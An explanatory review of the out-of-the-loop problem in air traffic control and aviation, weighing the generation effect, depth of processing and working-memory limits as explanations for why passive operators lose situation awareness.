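# The Generation Effect and Memory Explanations of Lost Awareness in Passive Operators

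## What do operators lose when a machine takes over their task?

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty people have noticing a fault and taking over a task that automation has been doing for them. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have described it among pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial plant operators. It usually affects passive operators, who watch or approve a machine's decisions without making the decisions themselves. A passive operator may sit in front of the same displays for as long as someone doing the work by hand and still know less about the state of the task.

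Researchers disagree about why passive operators lose awareness. One explanation is that people tend to remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read (the generation effect), and a passive operator has produced none of the decisions. A rival explanation is that passive operators pay less attention or tire of watching.

The practical effects are clearer than their cause. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley write that passive operators react more slowly to a malfunction than people actively controlling the system. They may also not know which correction would stabilise it, and may have lost the manual skill to make that correction. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so that the pilot did not notice the trouble until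 the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet. They also cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on did not sound.

### A controller takes back a sector

An air traffic controller's main duty is to keep aircraft apart within their sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries that aircraft cross between take-off and landing. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports that American rules at the time required aircraft to be five miles apart horizontally or, failing that, 1,000 feet apart vertically below 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet apart above it.

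Suppose that for the past half hour, software has predicted conflicts, chosen turns and changes of altitude, and sent them to the pilots while the controller watched. The software stops with thirteen aircraft on the display. Flight 218 is descending from 35,000 feet to 31,000, and Flight 640 is cruising at 33,000 feet on a crossing route. The software had planned to turn Flight 640 before the two met, but it had not sent the instruction. The display still shows each aircraft's position, call sign, altitude and speed, but it may not show the planned turn.

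Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, describe the position relief briefing, in which two controllers work through a checklist when one takes over a sector from the other. The incoming controller typically learns enough from it to do the job. Endsley and Rodgers also stress that controllers build up their knowledge of a sector over time, because an aircraft's recent behaviour helps them predict where it will go next. When software fails without warning, the controller gets no such briefing and has to rely on whatever he or she picked up while watching.

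Slides from SA Technologies, engineer Mica Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. In this example, a loud alarm would alert the controller to the failure but give no information about Flight 640.

### Situation awareness and its levels

Controllers call the knowledge they need at such a moment "the picture", and human factors researchers call it situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, which much of the later work adopts, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation (Level 1), comprehending what they mean (Level 2), and projecting what will happen to them in the near future (Level 3). To establish what these levels consist of in air traffic control, Endsley and Rodgers interviewed eight controllers teaching at the academy of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and listed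 what a controller would ideally know.

Level 1 covers the individual facts. The controller in the example has Level 1 awareness if he or she knows that Flight 218 is passing 34,500 feet, that its pilot has permission to descend to 31,000, and that Flight 640 is level at 33,000. Knowing whether the pilot repeated the instruction back correctly is also part of Level 1.

Level 2 is knowing what the facts mean together. Flight 218's descent matters to Flight 640 because it passes through Flight 640's altitude and the two aircraft are already getting closer. Level 3 is knowing what will happen next, which here means knowing whether the two will be within five miles of each other when their altitudes match, and whether turning Flight 640 left would only send it towards a third aircraft.

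Each level draws on the one below, but good awareness at one level does not guarantee it at the next. Endsley and Rodgers suggest that a novice may perceive as much as an experienced controller but fail to combine the information. They also distinguish situation awareness from the decision that follows it. An expert who misreads the situation can choose badly, while a beginner may understand it and still not know what to do.

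### How researchers measure it

A freeze probe is a test of awareness in which the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and has the operator answer questions about the situation from memory. The best-known form is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In a 1997 study, Endsley and Rodgers adapted it for twenty working air traffic controllers in Atlanta, who watched replays of real incidents in which aircraft had come too close together. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the incident and stopped twice. At each stop, the controllers received a map of the sector with no aircraft on it. They marked every aircraft they could remember, filled in details such as its altitude, speed and heading, and named the pairs that were too close or soon would be.

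On average, they reported about two thirds of the aircraft present. For those aircraft, they gave the altitude to within 300 feet about 60 per cent of the time and the speed to within ten knots only 28 per cent of the time. They picked out 86 per cent of the pairs in conflict, but Endsley and Rodgers did not count false alarms against them, so this figure may overstate their accuracy. They identified 23 per cent of the aircraft that, like Flight 218, had not yet finished carrying out an instruction.

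These controllers were watching traffic that other people had directed, which Endsley and Rodgers saw as a rough stand-in for watching automation. But no group directed the same traffic for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores how much the controllers lost by watching. Controllers who direct traffic themselves also forget a good deal. Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (1997), in *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control*, describe an earlier experiment in which three controllers, after handling traffic themselves, placed about 95 per cent of the aircraft within ten nautical miles of their true positions. Given an aircraft's call sign, the same controllers could recall its speed only 6 per cent of the time, so failing to recall a speed is weak evidence that a controller has lost awareness of the traffic.

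Controllers can also answer correctly without remembering the traffic. A controller might know that a Southwest flight was a Boeing 737 because the airline flew nothing else. Gronlund and colleagues asked their participants whether they remembered each answer or knew it from past experience.

The main alternative is the real-time probe, which leaves the displays in view and scores the operator's speed as well as accuracy. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, gave both kinds of test to twelve instructors directing simulated traffic. In the freeze version, a laptop beeped, the simulation stopped, and the instructor turned away from the radar to answer. In the real-time version, called the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the instructor's telephone line rang and an experimenter read out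 the question while the traffic kept moving. Some questions were about the present (which of two flights was lower) and others about the future (whether two flights would get in each other's way).

Most people answer correctly because the answer is usually there to find, so their response time is more informative than their accuracy. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick up the line and about four more to answer. Durso and colleagues argue that this method gives credit for knowing where to look. A controller has little reason to memorise a call sign that is always on the screen, but would score worse on a freeze probe for not having done so.

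Both methods have drawbacks. A freeze probe tests recall that the job may not require, so it could be criticised for favouring explanations based on memory. A real-time probe interferes with the work. In *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in a Low Fidelity Air Traffic Control Simulation*, Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008) found that answer times predicted performance better than accuracy did, but people performed worse when they had to answer questions during the task.

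Results also depend on which questions are asked. Durso and colleagues counted how many instructions each instructor still had to give when a scenario ended, reasoning that an efficient controller leaves fewer. In the freeze condition, instructors who answered more questions about the future left fewer instructions outstanding, while those who answered more questions about the present left more. With twelve participants and three questions of each type, this result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be wary of any single score for situation awareness.

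### The proposed causes

*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) tested something close to the example above. Controllers directed simulated traffic as usual in some half-hour scenarios and only monitored it in others. When monitoring, they took longer to answer real-time probes and placed fewer aircraft correctly on the display from memory. Heavier traffic slowed their answers sharply, but only when they were monitoring. In questionnaires, however, they reported that their awareness had not suffered.

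Researchers usually propose four causes for a loss of this sort:

- Operators lose manual skills that they no longer practise.
- Automation changes or removes feedback, such as the radio exchanges through which a controller learns what pilots are doing.
- Operators watch less well. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement), and they may check a machine less often than its reliability warrants (complacency).
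- Operators process information passively. Kaber and Endsley divide a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. A passive operator still scans the displays, much as an active one does, but no longer plans, chooses or acts.

Lost skill matters a great deal once the operator has to act, but it cannot explain what Willems and Truitt observed, because the same controllers did both jobs in short scenarios. Poorer feedback may have contributed, since the monitoring controllers did not talk to pilots, but feedback depends heavily on the system's design, and designers can often restore it. The dispute over memory is about the other two causes. If passive processing is responsible, operators who watch the displays faithfully should still know less than operators who make the decisions. If complacency and poor vigilance are responsible, the loss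 should come from what the operators failed to look at.

### Three failures that look the same

Suppose the controller does nothing about Flights 218 and 640 after the software stops. A colleague would see only the inaction, which could have at least three causes. The controller may have been busy with another part of the sector when the software sent the instruction to descend, and never taken it in. The controller may have read the instruction but forgotten it by the time the software stopped. Or the controller may remember both aircraft's altitudes but not realise that one is about to descend through the other's path.

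A freeze probe can distinguish only some of these failures. A controller who never saw the instruction for Flight 218 to descend and one who forgot it will both leave a blank when asked which altitude the flight was descending to. A controller who failed to understand what the instruction implied will answer correctly, and will go wrong only on a later question about which aircraft are in conflict.

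Endsley's classification of errors, which she and Rodgers reproduce in their 1997 report, puts failures to perceive information correctly under Level 1 and failures of understanding under Level 2. Not looking and forgetting both fall under Level 1, but the classification lists them as separate causes. Endsley and Rodgers summarise an analysis by Jones and Endsley of incidents that controllers and pilots had reported voluntarily to NASA. Among the controllers' errors, 69 per cent were at Level 1 and 19 per cent at Level 2. Failure to monitor or observe information accounted for about half of the Level 1 errors, and forgetting for 18 per cent.

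Those figures are poor evidence about passive operators, although they seem to suggest that not looking is the more common problem. The controllers were mostly directing traffic themselves, the reports came from volunteers, and Endsley and Rodgers concede that such reports often contain too little information to establish why an error happened. Someone who has completely forgotten seeing an aircraft may also report, in good faith, never having seen it.

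More than one failure can occur in the same incident. In their 1994 report, Endsley and Rodgers describe a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had recognised that the two might conflict, but became absorbed in other tasks and stopped following them. The controller who took over never received this information because the first did not mention the aircraft. One of the pilots swerved in time to avoid a collision, but the manoeuvre injured twenty-four people.

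A memory explanation can account only for information that an operator took in and then lost. But people take in information to different degrees. For example, a controller can read an altitude on the screen without registering that it is lower than that of the aircraft alongside.

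## What is the generation effect, and when does it fail?

The generation effect is the tendency to remember material better after producing it than after reading it. Slamecka and Graf (1978) named it in *The Generation Effect*. They found that earlier research on memory for words contained little solid evidence for the common belief that people learn better by doing than by being told. Some experiments had compared participants who made up their own answers with participants who learned answers supplied by the experimenter. That comparison is unfair because people may make up words that they find easy to remember.

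Slamecka and Graf needed both groups to study the same words. In the generate condition, they gave each participant a rule, a word and the first letter of a second word. Given the rule "synonym", the word "rapid" and the letter "f", nearly everyone produces "fast". In the read condition, participants saw "rapid" and "fast" together on a card. Participants in both conditions said both words aloud.

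### Five experiments with word pairs

In the first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 cards, 20 for each of five rules. Depending on the rule, the second word was an associate of the first (lamp–light), a member of the same category (ruby–diamond), its opposite (long–short), a synonym (sea–ocean) or a rhyme (save–cave). The students then tried to pick the words they had studied from sets of three. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident when they were right. The size of the advantage did not depend reliably on the rule, or on whether students worked at their own pace or had four seconds for each card.

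In a second experiment, twelve students generated some words and read others, and the advantage of generating remained. Some of them did not know that a memory test was coming, but this made no difference. The students correctly identified whether they had generated or read 74 per cent of the words they recognised, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Slamecka and Graf's third experiment is relevant to the dispute about attention. They tested some students on the first words of 66 rhyming pairs and others on the second words. Generating the second words greatly improved recognition of them but had no detectable effect on recognition of the first words. If generating a word simply made people attend more closely to the whole card, they should have remembered the first words better too.

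The results were less clear for recall, in which people have to produce the words themselves. When twelve students wrote down as many second words as they could without prompts, they remembered more of those they had generated than those they had read, although the gap narrowed over five rounds of study and testing. In a final experiment, students saw one word of each pair and had to recall the other. Across five rounds, they recalled 68 per cent of the second words they had generated and 61 per cent of those they had read. For the first words, which nobody generated, the figures were 53 and 51 per cent. The difference between these two gains was not statistically reliable, so we cannot say that the benefit is confined to generated words in recall, as we can for recognition.

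### How large the effect is

Bertsch and colleagues reviewed 86 studies in 2007 and estimated the average benefit of generating at 0.40 standard deviations. In a later meta-analysis of 126 articles published between 1978 and 2019, the average benefit was about 10 percentage points. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, possibly because some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The estimate was still 8 points after an adjustment for this.

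The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment or test | Average gain from generating (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All results | 10.2 |
| The same people generate and read | 14.4 |
| Different people generate and read | 7.3 |
| One list mixes generated and read items | 14.4 |
| Generated and read items come in separate lists or blocks | 10.3 |
| Words | 13.3 |
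| Numbers | 20.8 |
| Made-up words | 0.4 |
| Recognition | 14.4 |
| Recall with a prompt | 13.2 |
| Recall without a prompt | 9.5 |
| Memory for the item | 12.3 |
| Memory for the context in which it appeared | 3.2 |

The gain was also larger when people did not expect a memory test, because expecting one makes people read more carefully but barely changes how well they remember what they generate. The gain was about 7 points larger when the test came more than a day later, but controllers usually have to remember an aircraft for much less time than that.

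People also remembered their own answers better when the task left them more choice, for example when they received a first word but no rule or initial letter. A controller choosing among several possible turns has more freedom than a student who must think of a synonym beginning with "f", so this result, if anything, supports the memory explanation of lost awareness in passive operators.

### Why generating might help

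An early explanation was that generating a word takes more mental effort than reading it, and that the extra effort strengthens the memory. If so, harder generation tasks should produce a larger advantage. In the 27 comparisons in the meta-analysis that allowed a check, the advantage was 17.7 points for easy tasks and 17.1 for hard ones. The check is imperfect because it relied on each experimenter's judgement of which tasks were hard, but it gives little reason to think that making an operator's work harder would by itself improve their memory.

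The semantic activation theory is based on a case where generating a word doesn't help people remember it. In 1982, McElroy and Slamecka asked people to generate rhymes, some of which were real words (sand–band) and some invented (sand–dand). Generating improved memory only for the real words. According to the theory, producing a word activates what a person already knows about its meaning, and an invented word has no meaning to activate.

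Later work suggests a looser requirement. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found a generation effect for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup", even though "cheese" and "ketchup" are both ordinary words. They concluded that the item has to form a single unit for the person remembering it, and that being in that person's vocabulary is neither necessary nor sufficient. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* reports that generating even helped people learn invented words paired with common English nouns.

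Some aircraft data probably meet this requirement better than others. An experienced controller may well treat "descending to 31,000" as a unit, as most people treat "cheesecake". An arbitrary call sign is more like a made-up word, at least until the controller has dealt with that aircraft a few times.

The most prominent explanation is the multifactor account, which grew out of work by Hirshman and Bjork (1988). They found that the size of the effect varied with the type of recall test in a way that no single mechanism could explain. Storm, Hickman and Bjork (2016), in *Improving encoding strategies as a function of test knowledge and experience*, describe the version that developed from it. Depending on the task, generating can strengthen one or more of the following:

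- information about the item itself, such as how the word "fast" looks;
- the relation between the item and its prompt, such as the fact that "fast" means the same as "rapid";
- relations among the items across the whole list, such as several of them being animals.

Generating a word should help memory only if it strengthens the information that the later test requires. Recognising a word depends heavily on information about the word itself, recalling it from a prompt depends on the relation between the prompt and the word, and recalling a list without prompts depends on what connects its members.

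Suppose a controller decides to turn Flight 640 because Flight 218 is descending through its altitude. Making that decision should strengthen the controller's memory of how the two aircraft are related. This should help the controller answer a question about which pairs are in conflict, but not necessarily one about Flight 640's speed.

The pooled results fit this account reasonably well, since generating helped on all three types of test. But the evidence is partly circular, because researchers usually look at which test generating helped on and infer from that what it strengthened. Few have measured the two separately.

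A related account holds that people benefit from generating an answer when the test lets them repeat the steps they used to produce it. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* uses this idea to explain why generating answers helped people with difficult multiplication problems but not with simple ones. Slamecka and Graf also considered depth of processing, which is how far people analyse material for its meaning. They doubted that it caused the generation effect because the effect was as large for rhymes as for synonyms in their experiments.

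### Mixed and separate lists

In many of these experiments, the same person generates some words and reads others. That person may notice the difference and give the generated words extra attention at the expense of the rest. Hirshman and Bjork concluded that such designs exaggerate the effect. When different people do the generating and the reading, the average gain falls by about half, from 14.4 points to 7.3. Because some gain remains, favouring the generated words cannot be the whole explanation.

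In some experiments with separate lists, however, the gain vanishes or even reverses. Matuschak quotes a likely reason in *Generation effect*, a page of research notes. People who generate every item on a list concentrate on individual items and lose track of their order, which can cancel the gain in unprompted recall. Mulligan and Peterson found in 2015 that people who had read a list recalled more of it straight away than people who had generated it, but forgot more over the next two days.

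Automation often takes over a whole task, so a controller's situation tends to resemble separate lists more than a mixed one. For example, Willems and Truitt's controllers had no aircraft of their own to favour over the rest while they were monitoring. The figures for mixed lists would therefore overstate how much their memory could suffer from monitoring. The loss of order is also a concern because a controller often needs to know which of two instructions came later.

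### Memory for context

Context means the circumstances in which a person met an item, such as the room, the speaker's voice or the colour of the print. Generating an item helps memory for its context much less than memory for the item itself, and the effect depends on the kind of detail. In the pooled results, generating added 8 points to memory for details that people think about in terms of meaning, including where an item came from (source memory). For visual details such as typeface and colour, people who had only read the words did about 5 points better, although the published margin of error includes zero.

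One possible reason is that generating uses up attention that would otherwise go to the context. An experiment by Overman, Richard and Stephens, which the Psychonomic Society summarised in 2016, counts against this idea. Participants generated either opposites or rhymes, and then heard each pair of words in a male or a female voice. Both tasks improved memory for the words, but only generating rhymes, which directs people towards sound, also improved memory for the voice. Generating seems to help people remember a contextual detail when both involve the same kind of processing. Working out whether two flight paths cross might therefore not help a controller remember the colour of an aircraft's label, even if the colour was a warning.

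### Readers who catch up

People can also learn to read as effectively as they generate. DeWinstanley and Bjork (2004), in *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, showed that the effect can disappear once people have some experience with both methods and the test. Storm and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with students who studied a passage on genetics or self-esteem, one sentence at a time. Fourteen sentences contained a red word. The students copied the red words that were complete, and worked out the ones with missing letters before writing them down.

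On a fill-in-the-blank test, the students recalled 45 per cent of the words they had worked out and 26 per cent of those they had copied. After studying a second passage, they recalled 58 and 54 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. Recall of both kinds of word improved, but recall of the copied words improved more.

Explaining the effect to students seemed to work less well than letting them experience it. Another group skipped the first test and read a short explanation of why generating helps. On the second passage, these students recalled 36 per cent of the words they had worked out and 27 per cent of the words they had copied. This suggests that an explanation is not enough, but the gap was not reliably larger than the gap among students who had taken the first test.

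DeWinstanley and Bjork had thought that students would change how they read only after seeing that they remembered words better when they worked them out. To test this, Storm and colleagues biased the first passage for one group by making the easiest words the ones to copy. These students recalled 60 per cent of the copied words and 44 per cent of the ones they had worked out. Even so, on a second passage without this bias, they recalled the two kinds about equally well, at 59 and 61 per cent. Storm and colleagues suggest that students learn from a fill-in-the-blank test to pay attention to the rest of the sentence, as they had already been doing when they had to work a word out.

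This result complicates the memory explanation of passive operators. Experienced controllers have learned over years which facts they need when two aircraft converge. A controller who expects to take over might therefore read the traffic as thoroughly while watching as while directing it, and the generation effect would then explain little of what experts lose. But this may not hold for controllers who have to watch for hours. Storm and colleagues' students kept up their better reading for one short passage, with fifteen seconds for each sentence and nothing else to do.

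### Memory for one's own actions

Controllers directing traffic speak or type instructions as well as think of them, so research on memory for actions is also relevant. The enactment effect is people's tendency to remember actions they performed better than actions they only read or heard about. In a typical experiment, some people carry out small tasks such as clapping their hands or bouncing a ball, while others only receive the instructions. Koriat, Ben-Zur and Druch (1991), in *The contextualization of input and output events in memory*, cite evidence that planning or picturing the action does not explain the whole benefit, and that the movement itself contributes.

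Just expecting to act may also improve memory. In a separate 1990 study, Koriat, Ben-Zur and Nussbaum found that people remembered instructions better when they expected to carry them out than when they expected only to repeat them. Psychologists call this encoding for future action. It suggests that passive operators may differ a good deal from one another. An operator who watches expecting to take over might keep part of the benefit, while one who trusts the software to carry on might not, because they have no action to prepare for.

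Yet people are often unsure whether they have done something. Koriat and colleagues call keeping track of one's own acts "output monitoring". They cite an earlier survey in which people estimated that they went back to check the door after about 8 per cent of departures from home. In 99 per cent of those cases they had locked it. Someone who has locked the same door a thousand times easily remembers the act in general but has difficulty remembering whether it happened today.

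To test this, Koriat and colleagues seated forty students in pairs. The students in each pair took turns, with one performing a small task, such as stirring water in a cup, while the other watched. Halfway through, half the students changed rooms so everyone had a new partner. Afterwards, the students sorted a list of tasks into those from the first half, those from the second half and those that had not occurred.

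Participants recognised 98.3 per cent of the tasks they had performed and 94.2 per cent of those they had watched. But they correctly identified which half a task came from for 84.1 per cent of their own tasks, compared with 93.6 per cent of their partner's. Most of the extra errors were placing their own earlier tasks in the later half.

This experiment comes closer than a word list to the difference between directing air traffic and watching it, but it only partly supports the memory explanation. The students who watched forgot few of the tasks, though scores were so high that the test may have understated the advantage of performing. The watchers also remembered better than the performers when each task had happened. A controller who has told thirty aircraft to descend in half an hour may remember instructing Flight 218, but not whether this was before or after its last change of course.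 Someone who watched the software give the same instructions could conceivably remember the order better.

Koriat and colleagues did not find the same reversal with words. In another experiment, students generated some words and read others in two different rooms. They recognised 95 per cent of the words they had generated and 69 per cent of those they had read. They also remembered the room better for generated words (77 per cent against 61), a smaller advantage. The weakness in memory for one's own acts may therefore depend on physically performing them, or on being able to associate watched acts with another person.

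### From word lists to traffic

Slamecka and Graf's students said every word aloud, whether they had generated it or read it, so we know they noticed each one. A controller watching software direct traffic may never have looked at Flight 640. The generation effect is therefore a good explanation for lost awareness only when the controllers who directed traffic and those who watched looked at much the same information.

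For the generation effect to apply, the controller must also have generated the information that he or she later needs. A controller directing traffic by hand decides that Flight 640 should turn left, but reads its altitude from the display just as a passive operator would. The recognition experiments suggest that most of the memory benefit should be for the turn. The benefit could extend to the relation between Flights 640 and 218 if the controller had to work out that relation to decide on the turn. If a controller who only watched could not recall a speed, the generation effect would be a poor explanation, because controllers do not generate speeds unless they assign them.

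The effect would also matter most for information the controller can't look up, which in the example is the planned turn rather than the two altitudes. A controller who had chosen the turn would have a chance of remembering it.

The hardest condition to meet is that the information stays true long enough to be worth remembering. In the experiment, "fast" is still the right answer whenever the experimenter asks for it, but Flight 218 is at 34,500 feet for only a few seconds, and a controller who still thinks it is there a minute later is wrong. Slamecka and Graf never asked anyone to replace a generated word with a newer one, and Koriat and colleagues' results suggest that people are not especially good at knowing when they did things. The generation effect is therefore more likely to carry over to facts that stay true for several minutes, such as the altitude Flight 218 has permission to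 descend to, and to the controller's own plan for keeping it away from Flight 640.

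## How could depth of processing or working memory explain the loss?

Passive operators might remember less for reasons that don't depend on who produced the decision. A controller who chooses a turn has to think about how it will affect the surrounding traffic, and may remember the turn because of that thinking. Research on depth of processing supports this explanation. The controller also has a plan, which may be easier to keep in mind than a series of altitudes and headings. This second explanation draws on research into working memory, the small, short-lived store for what a person is currently thinking about. If either explanation is right, a controller who only watches could in principle remember as much as one who decides.

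### Thinking about meaning

In the early 1970s, most psychologists pictured memory as a set of stores. Information entered a sensory store, moved to a short-term store if the person attended to it, and reached a long-term store if the person rehearsed it enough. Craik and Lockhart (1972), in *Levels of Processing*, proposed focusing instead on how people process information. People first register physical features such as brightness and pitch, then recognise a pattern, and then work out what it means and what it reminds them of. Craik and Lockhart argued that a memory is a by-product of this analysis and lasts longer the deeper the analysis goes.

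They expected repetition alone to keep an altitude in mind but not to leave a lasting memory of it. A controller who silently repeated "32,000" would therefore soon forget it after a telephone call, while one who had thought about why the aircraft needed that altitude would remember it for longer.

Craik and Tulving (1975), in *Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory*, tested the idea in ten experiments. In the basic procedure, participants thought they were in a study of perception and reaction speed. They received a question, saw a word for a fifth of a second, and answered yes or no. The question was about the word's appearance (whether it was in capitals), its sound (whether it rhymed with "weight"), or its meaning (whether it would fit into a particular sentence). A memory test followed, usually without warning.

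In the second experiment, 24 students answered a question about each of 60 words and then tried to pick out those words from a list of 180. When the correct answer had been yes, they recognised 15 per cent of the words after a question about lettering and 81 per cent after a question about a sentence. When the correct answer had been no, they recognised 19 and 49 per cent.

Questions about meaning also took slightly longer to answer, but the extra time does not seem to explain the better memory. Craik and Tulving divided each student's answers into a faster and a slower half. The slow decisions about lettering took longer than the fast decisions about sentences. Yet among the words with a yes answer, students recognised 17 per cent after the slow lettering decisions and 73 per cent after the fast sentence decisions. In another experiment, matching a word to a pattern of consonants and vowels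 took longer than answering an easy question about its meaning, but led to poorer recognition.

Participants in these experiments judged words that someone else had chosen, much as a controller might judge an instruction that software has proposed. Although they generated no words themselves, their memory varied from 15 to 81 per cent depending on the question. That gap is several times the average benefit of generating, although it compares the least and most favourable questions.

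Participants also remembered words better when the answer was yes, even though they generally took no longer to say yes than no. Craik and Tulving suggest that a word and its question form a unit when the word fits. For example, "friend" fits a sentence about meeting someone in the street, while "cloud" does not. Controllers might similarly remember an instruction more easily if they can see how it fits the traffic.

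### Is the idea circular?

Critics of depth of processing object that researchers can too easily infer depth from memory itself, by saying that people deeply processed whatever they remember well and did not deeply process whatever they forget. Craik and Tulving acknowledged this danger and hoped to avoid it by using the time people took to answer a question as a separate measure of depth. Their results undermined this measure, because people could spend a long time on a shallow question and still remember little. They conceded that without response time they had no independent measure of depth.

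Craik and Tulving's fourth experiment raised another difficulty. They told the students to expect a memory test, which should have led the students to think about the meaning of every word, whatever the question. Yet how well the students remembered a word still depended heavily on the question. Craik and Tulving came to prefer the idea of elaboration (how richly people connect an item with other things they know) to a fixed sequence of levels.

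The charge of circularity does not invalidate Craik and Tulving's experiments, because they chose the questions before they saw the results, and few people would dispute that fitting a word into a sentence requires more understanding than checking its lettering. A controller's tasks are harder to rank. Comparing two altitudes might be deeper or shallower than remembering a pilot's last message. A researcher who ranks them only after seeing which one controllers remember can't use depth to explain the result.

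### When shallow processing works better

Morris, Bransford and Franks showed in 1977 that thinking about meaning does not always produce the best memory. As Matuschak notes in *Transfer-appropriate processing*, they had people study words by thinking about either what the words meant or what they rhymed with. When the later recognition test also involved rhymes, people who had studied the rhymes did better. Under this principle, called transfer-appropriate processing, people remember best when a test requires the same kind of thinking they did while studying.

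McDaniel, Friedman and Bourne (1978), in *Remembering the levels of information in words*, found a similar reversal. Thinking about meaning improved recall and recognition of spoken words, but thinking about appearance led to better scores on a visual test of memory for how the words looked.

A controller who takes over from software has to make decisions. Controllers who have been making decisions all along have practised this, unlike those who have been reading the display. The apparent size of the loss could therefore depend on the type of test. A passive operator who has been reading altitudes carefully might have an advantage on a freeze probe that covers only altitudes, even if that operator would struggle to choose the next instruction.

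Matching is unlikely to be the full explanation, however. Rantanen (1993), in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control on Air Traffic Controller Dynamic Memory*, discusses the 1990 experiments by Koriat, Ben-Zur and Nussbaum on people who expected to carry out instructions. They did worse when they got a test they had not expected. But people who had prepared to act and then had to recall the instructions still did better than people who had prepared to recall them.

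### Keeping track of things that change

*Air Traffic Controller Working Memory* (Stein and Garland, 1993), a report for the FAA, lists what controllers have to hold in working memory, including altitudes, speeds, headings, call signs, weather and expected conflicts. Controllers need most of this information for three to five minutes and then discard it.

Psychologists have long known that working memory is small, but their estimates of its size vary. Craik and Lockhart cite estimates of two to four words from one kind of test and five to nine items from another. Young adults can repeat as many as 20 words if the words form a sentence. The usual explanation is that people combine items into larger units, called chunks, so a familiar phrase takes up one place in memory rather than one per word.

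A controller's information also keeps changing. Running memory, which is memory for the latest value of something that changes, seems to have an even lower limit. In experiments that Yntema summarised in 1963, people tracked several objects whose attributes kept changing. According to Rantanen, they made mistakes with only two or three things to follow. Regular changes in a single variable did not help much, but Yntema found that orderly relations between the current values of different variables could help a great deal. A controller might benefit similarly from knowing that every aircraft in a queue is flying at the same speed.

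Schoppek (2000), in *Memory for Continually Changing Information*, describes a 1997 experiment in which Venturino asked 100 people to keep track of two, four or six facts about fire engines. A new fact replaced an old one every seven seconds, and participants occasionally had to give a current value. In 1960, Yntema and Mueser had found that people did worse when tracking one attribute of many objects than many attributes of one object. They attributed this to interference between values of the same attribute, but the two conditions also differed in the number of objects. Venturino varied the number of objects separately from the similarity of the facts, and found that similarity mattered much more. For example, six numbers of firefighters were harder to track than six facts of different kinds.

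In 44 per cent of their errors, people gave the value that had been correct before the last change. They also gave these outdated answers faster than other wrong answers. Air traffic resembles the harder version of the task, because every aircraft has an altitude, a speed and a heading that a controller could confuse with those of other aircraft.

Schoppek built a mathematical model to see whether ordinary forgetting could explain Venturino's results. In the model, each change leaves a separate memory. If a person is tracking *n* values and each change replaces one of them at random, the chance that a given value is still correct after *k* further changes is (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With six values, this is about 40 per cent after five changes, or 35 seconds.

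The memory of the value fades separately. Schoppek set the odds of retrieving it at 2*r*/√*t*, where *r* is the number of times the person has repeated the value and *t* is its age in seconds. After 12 repetitions, the odds of retrieving a value 35 seconds old would be about four to one. The person could therefore easily remember a value that was no longer true.

Schoppek also allowed for interference between values of the same kind. The model then accounted for 89 per cent of the variation across Venturino's twelve conditions, although Schoppek had adjusted two parameters to fit those same results. If the model is right, people do not need a special store for changing information, and they should repeat only the newest value, because repeating older ones makes the newest harder to retrieve. This complicates any explanation in which active controllers simply have stronger memories, since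 a strong memory of the altitude a minute ago could interfere with recalling the current altitude more than a weak one would.

### How controllers manage

Controllers routinely handle more aircraft than these limits seem to allow. One reason may be that Yntema's participants had to remember unrelated letters, shapes, colours and names of animals and foods. Rantanen argues that such meaningless material may make human memory look worse than it is. He also reports the engineering psychologist Neville Moray's suggestion that controllers remember more because they partly generate the information themselves by handling the flights.

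Chunking is another possible explanation. Rantanen describes how controllers near an airport often line up arriving aircraft at the same altitude and speed, with enough distance between them. They can then follow one line instead of several aircraft. Coeterier found in 1971 that controllers began to group aircraft in twos and threes once they had more than six to handle.

Experience helps because controllers see the same routes and traffic patterns again and again. Rantanen compares them to chess masters, who by one estimate know up to 50,000 arrangements of pieces and can quickly recognise a familiar one. Controllers who recognise a pattern need to remember only how the current traffic differs from it.

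In 1995, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed a broader theory of expert memory, in which experts store information in long-term memory while they work and keep in mind only the cues they need to retrieve it. They called this long-term working memory. It could help explain how controllers keep information for three to five minutes, even though unrehearsed information disappeared from the short-term store within about 30 seconds in the research that Craik and Lockhart reviewed. It could also explain how a controller returns to a problem after an interruption.

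Experts acquire this ability through long practice in their own field, so an experienced controller might keep much of it while only watching. But controllers create some of the patterns they use. If software keeps aircraft apart by slightly changing each one's speed, a watching controller may find no orderly line to remember.

### One climb, three roles

Stein and Garland give an example of how a decision might reduce the load on working memory. A controller notices that two aircraft, TCA-483 and TWA-358, may come into conflict. The controller clears TCA-483 to climb to 32,000 feet, then crosses out "300" on its flight progress strip (a paper slip with one flight's data) and writes "320". Meanwhile, TWA-358 reports reaching its cruising altitude of 30,000 feet.

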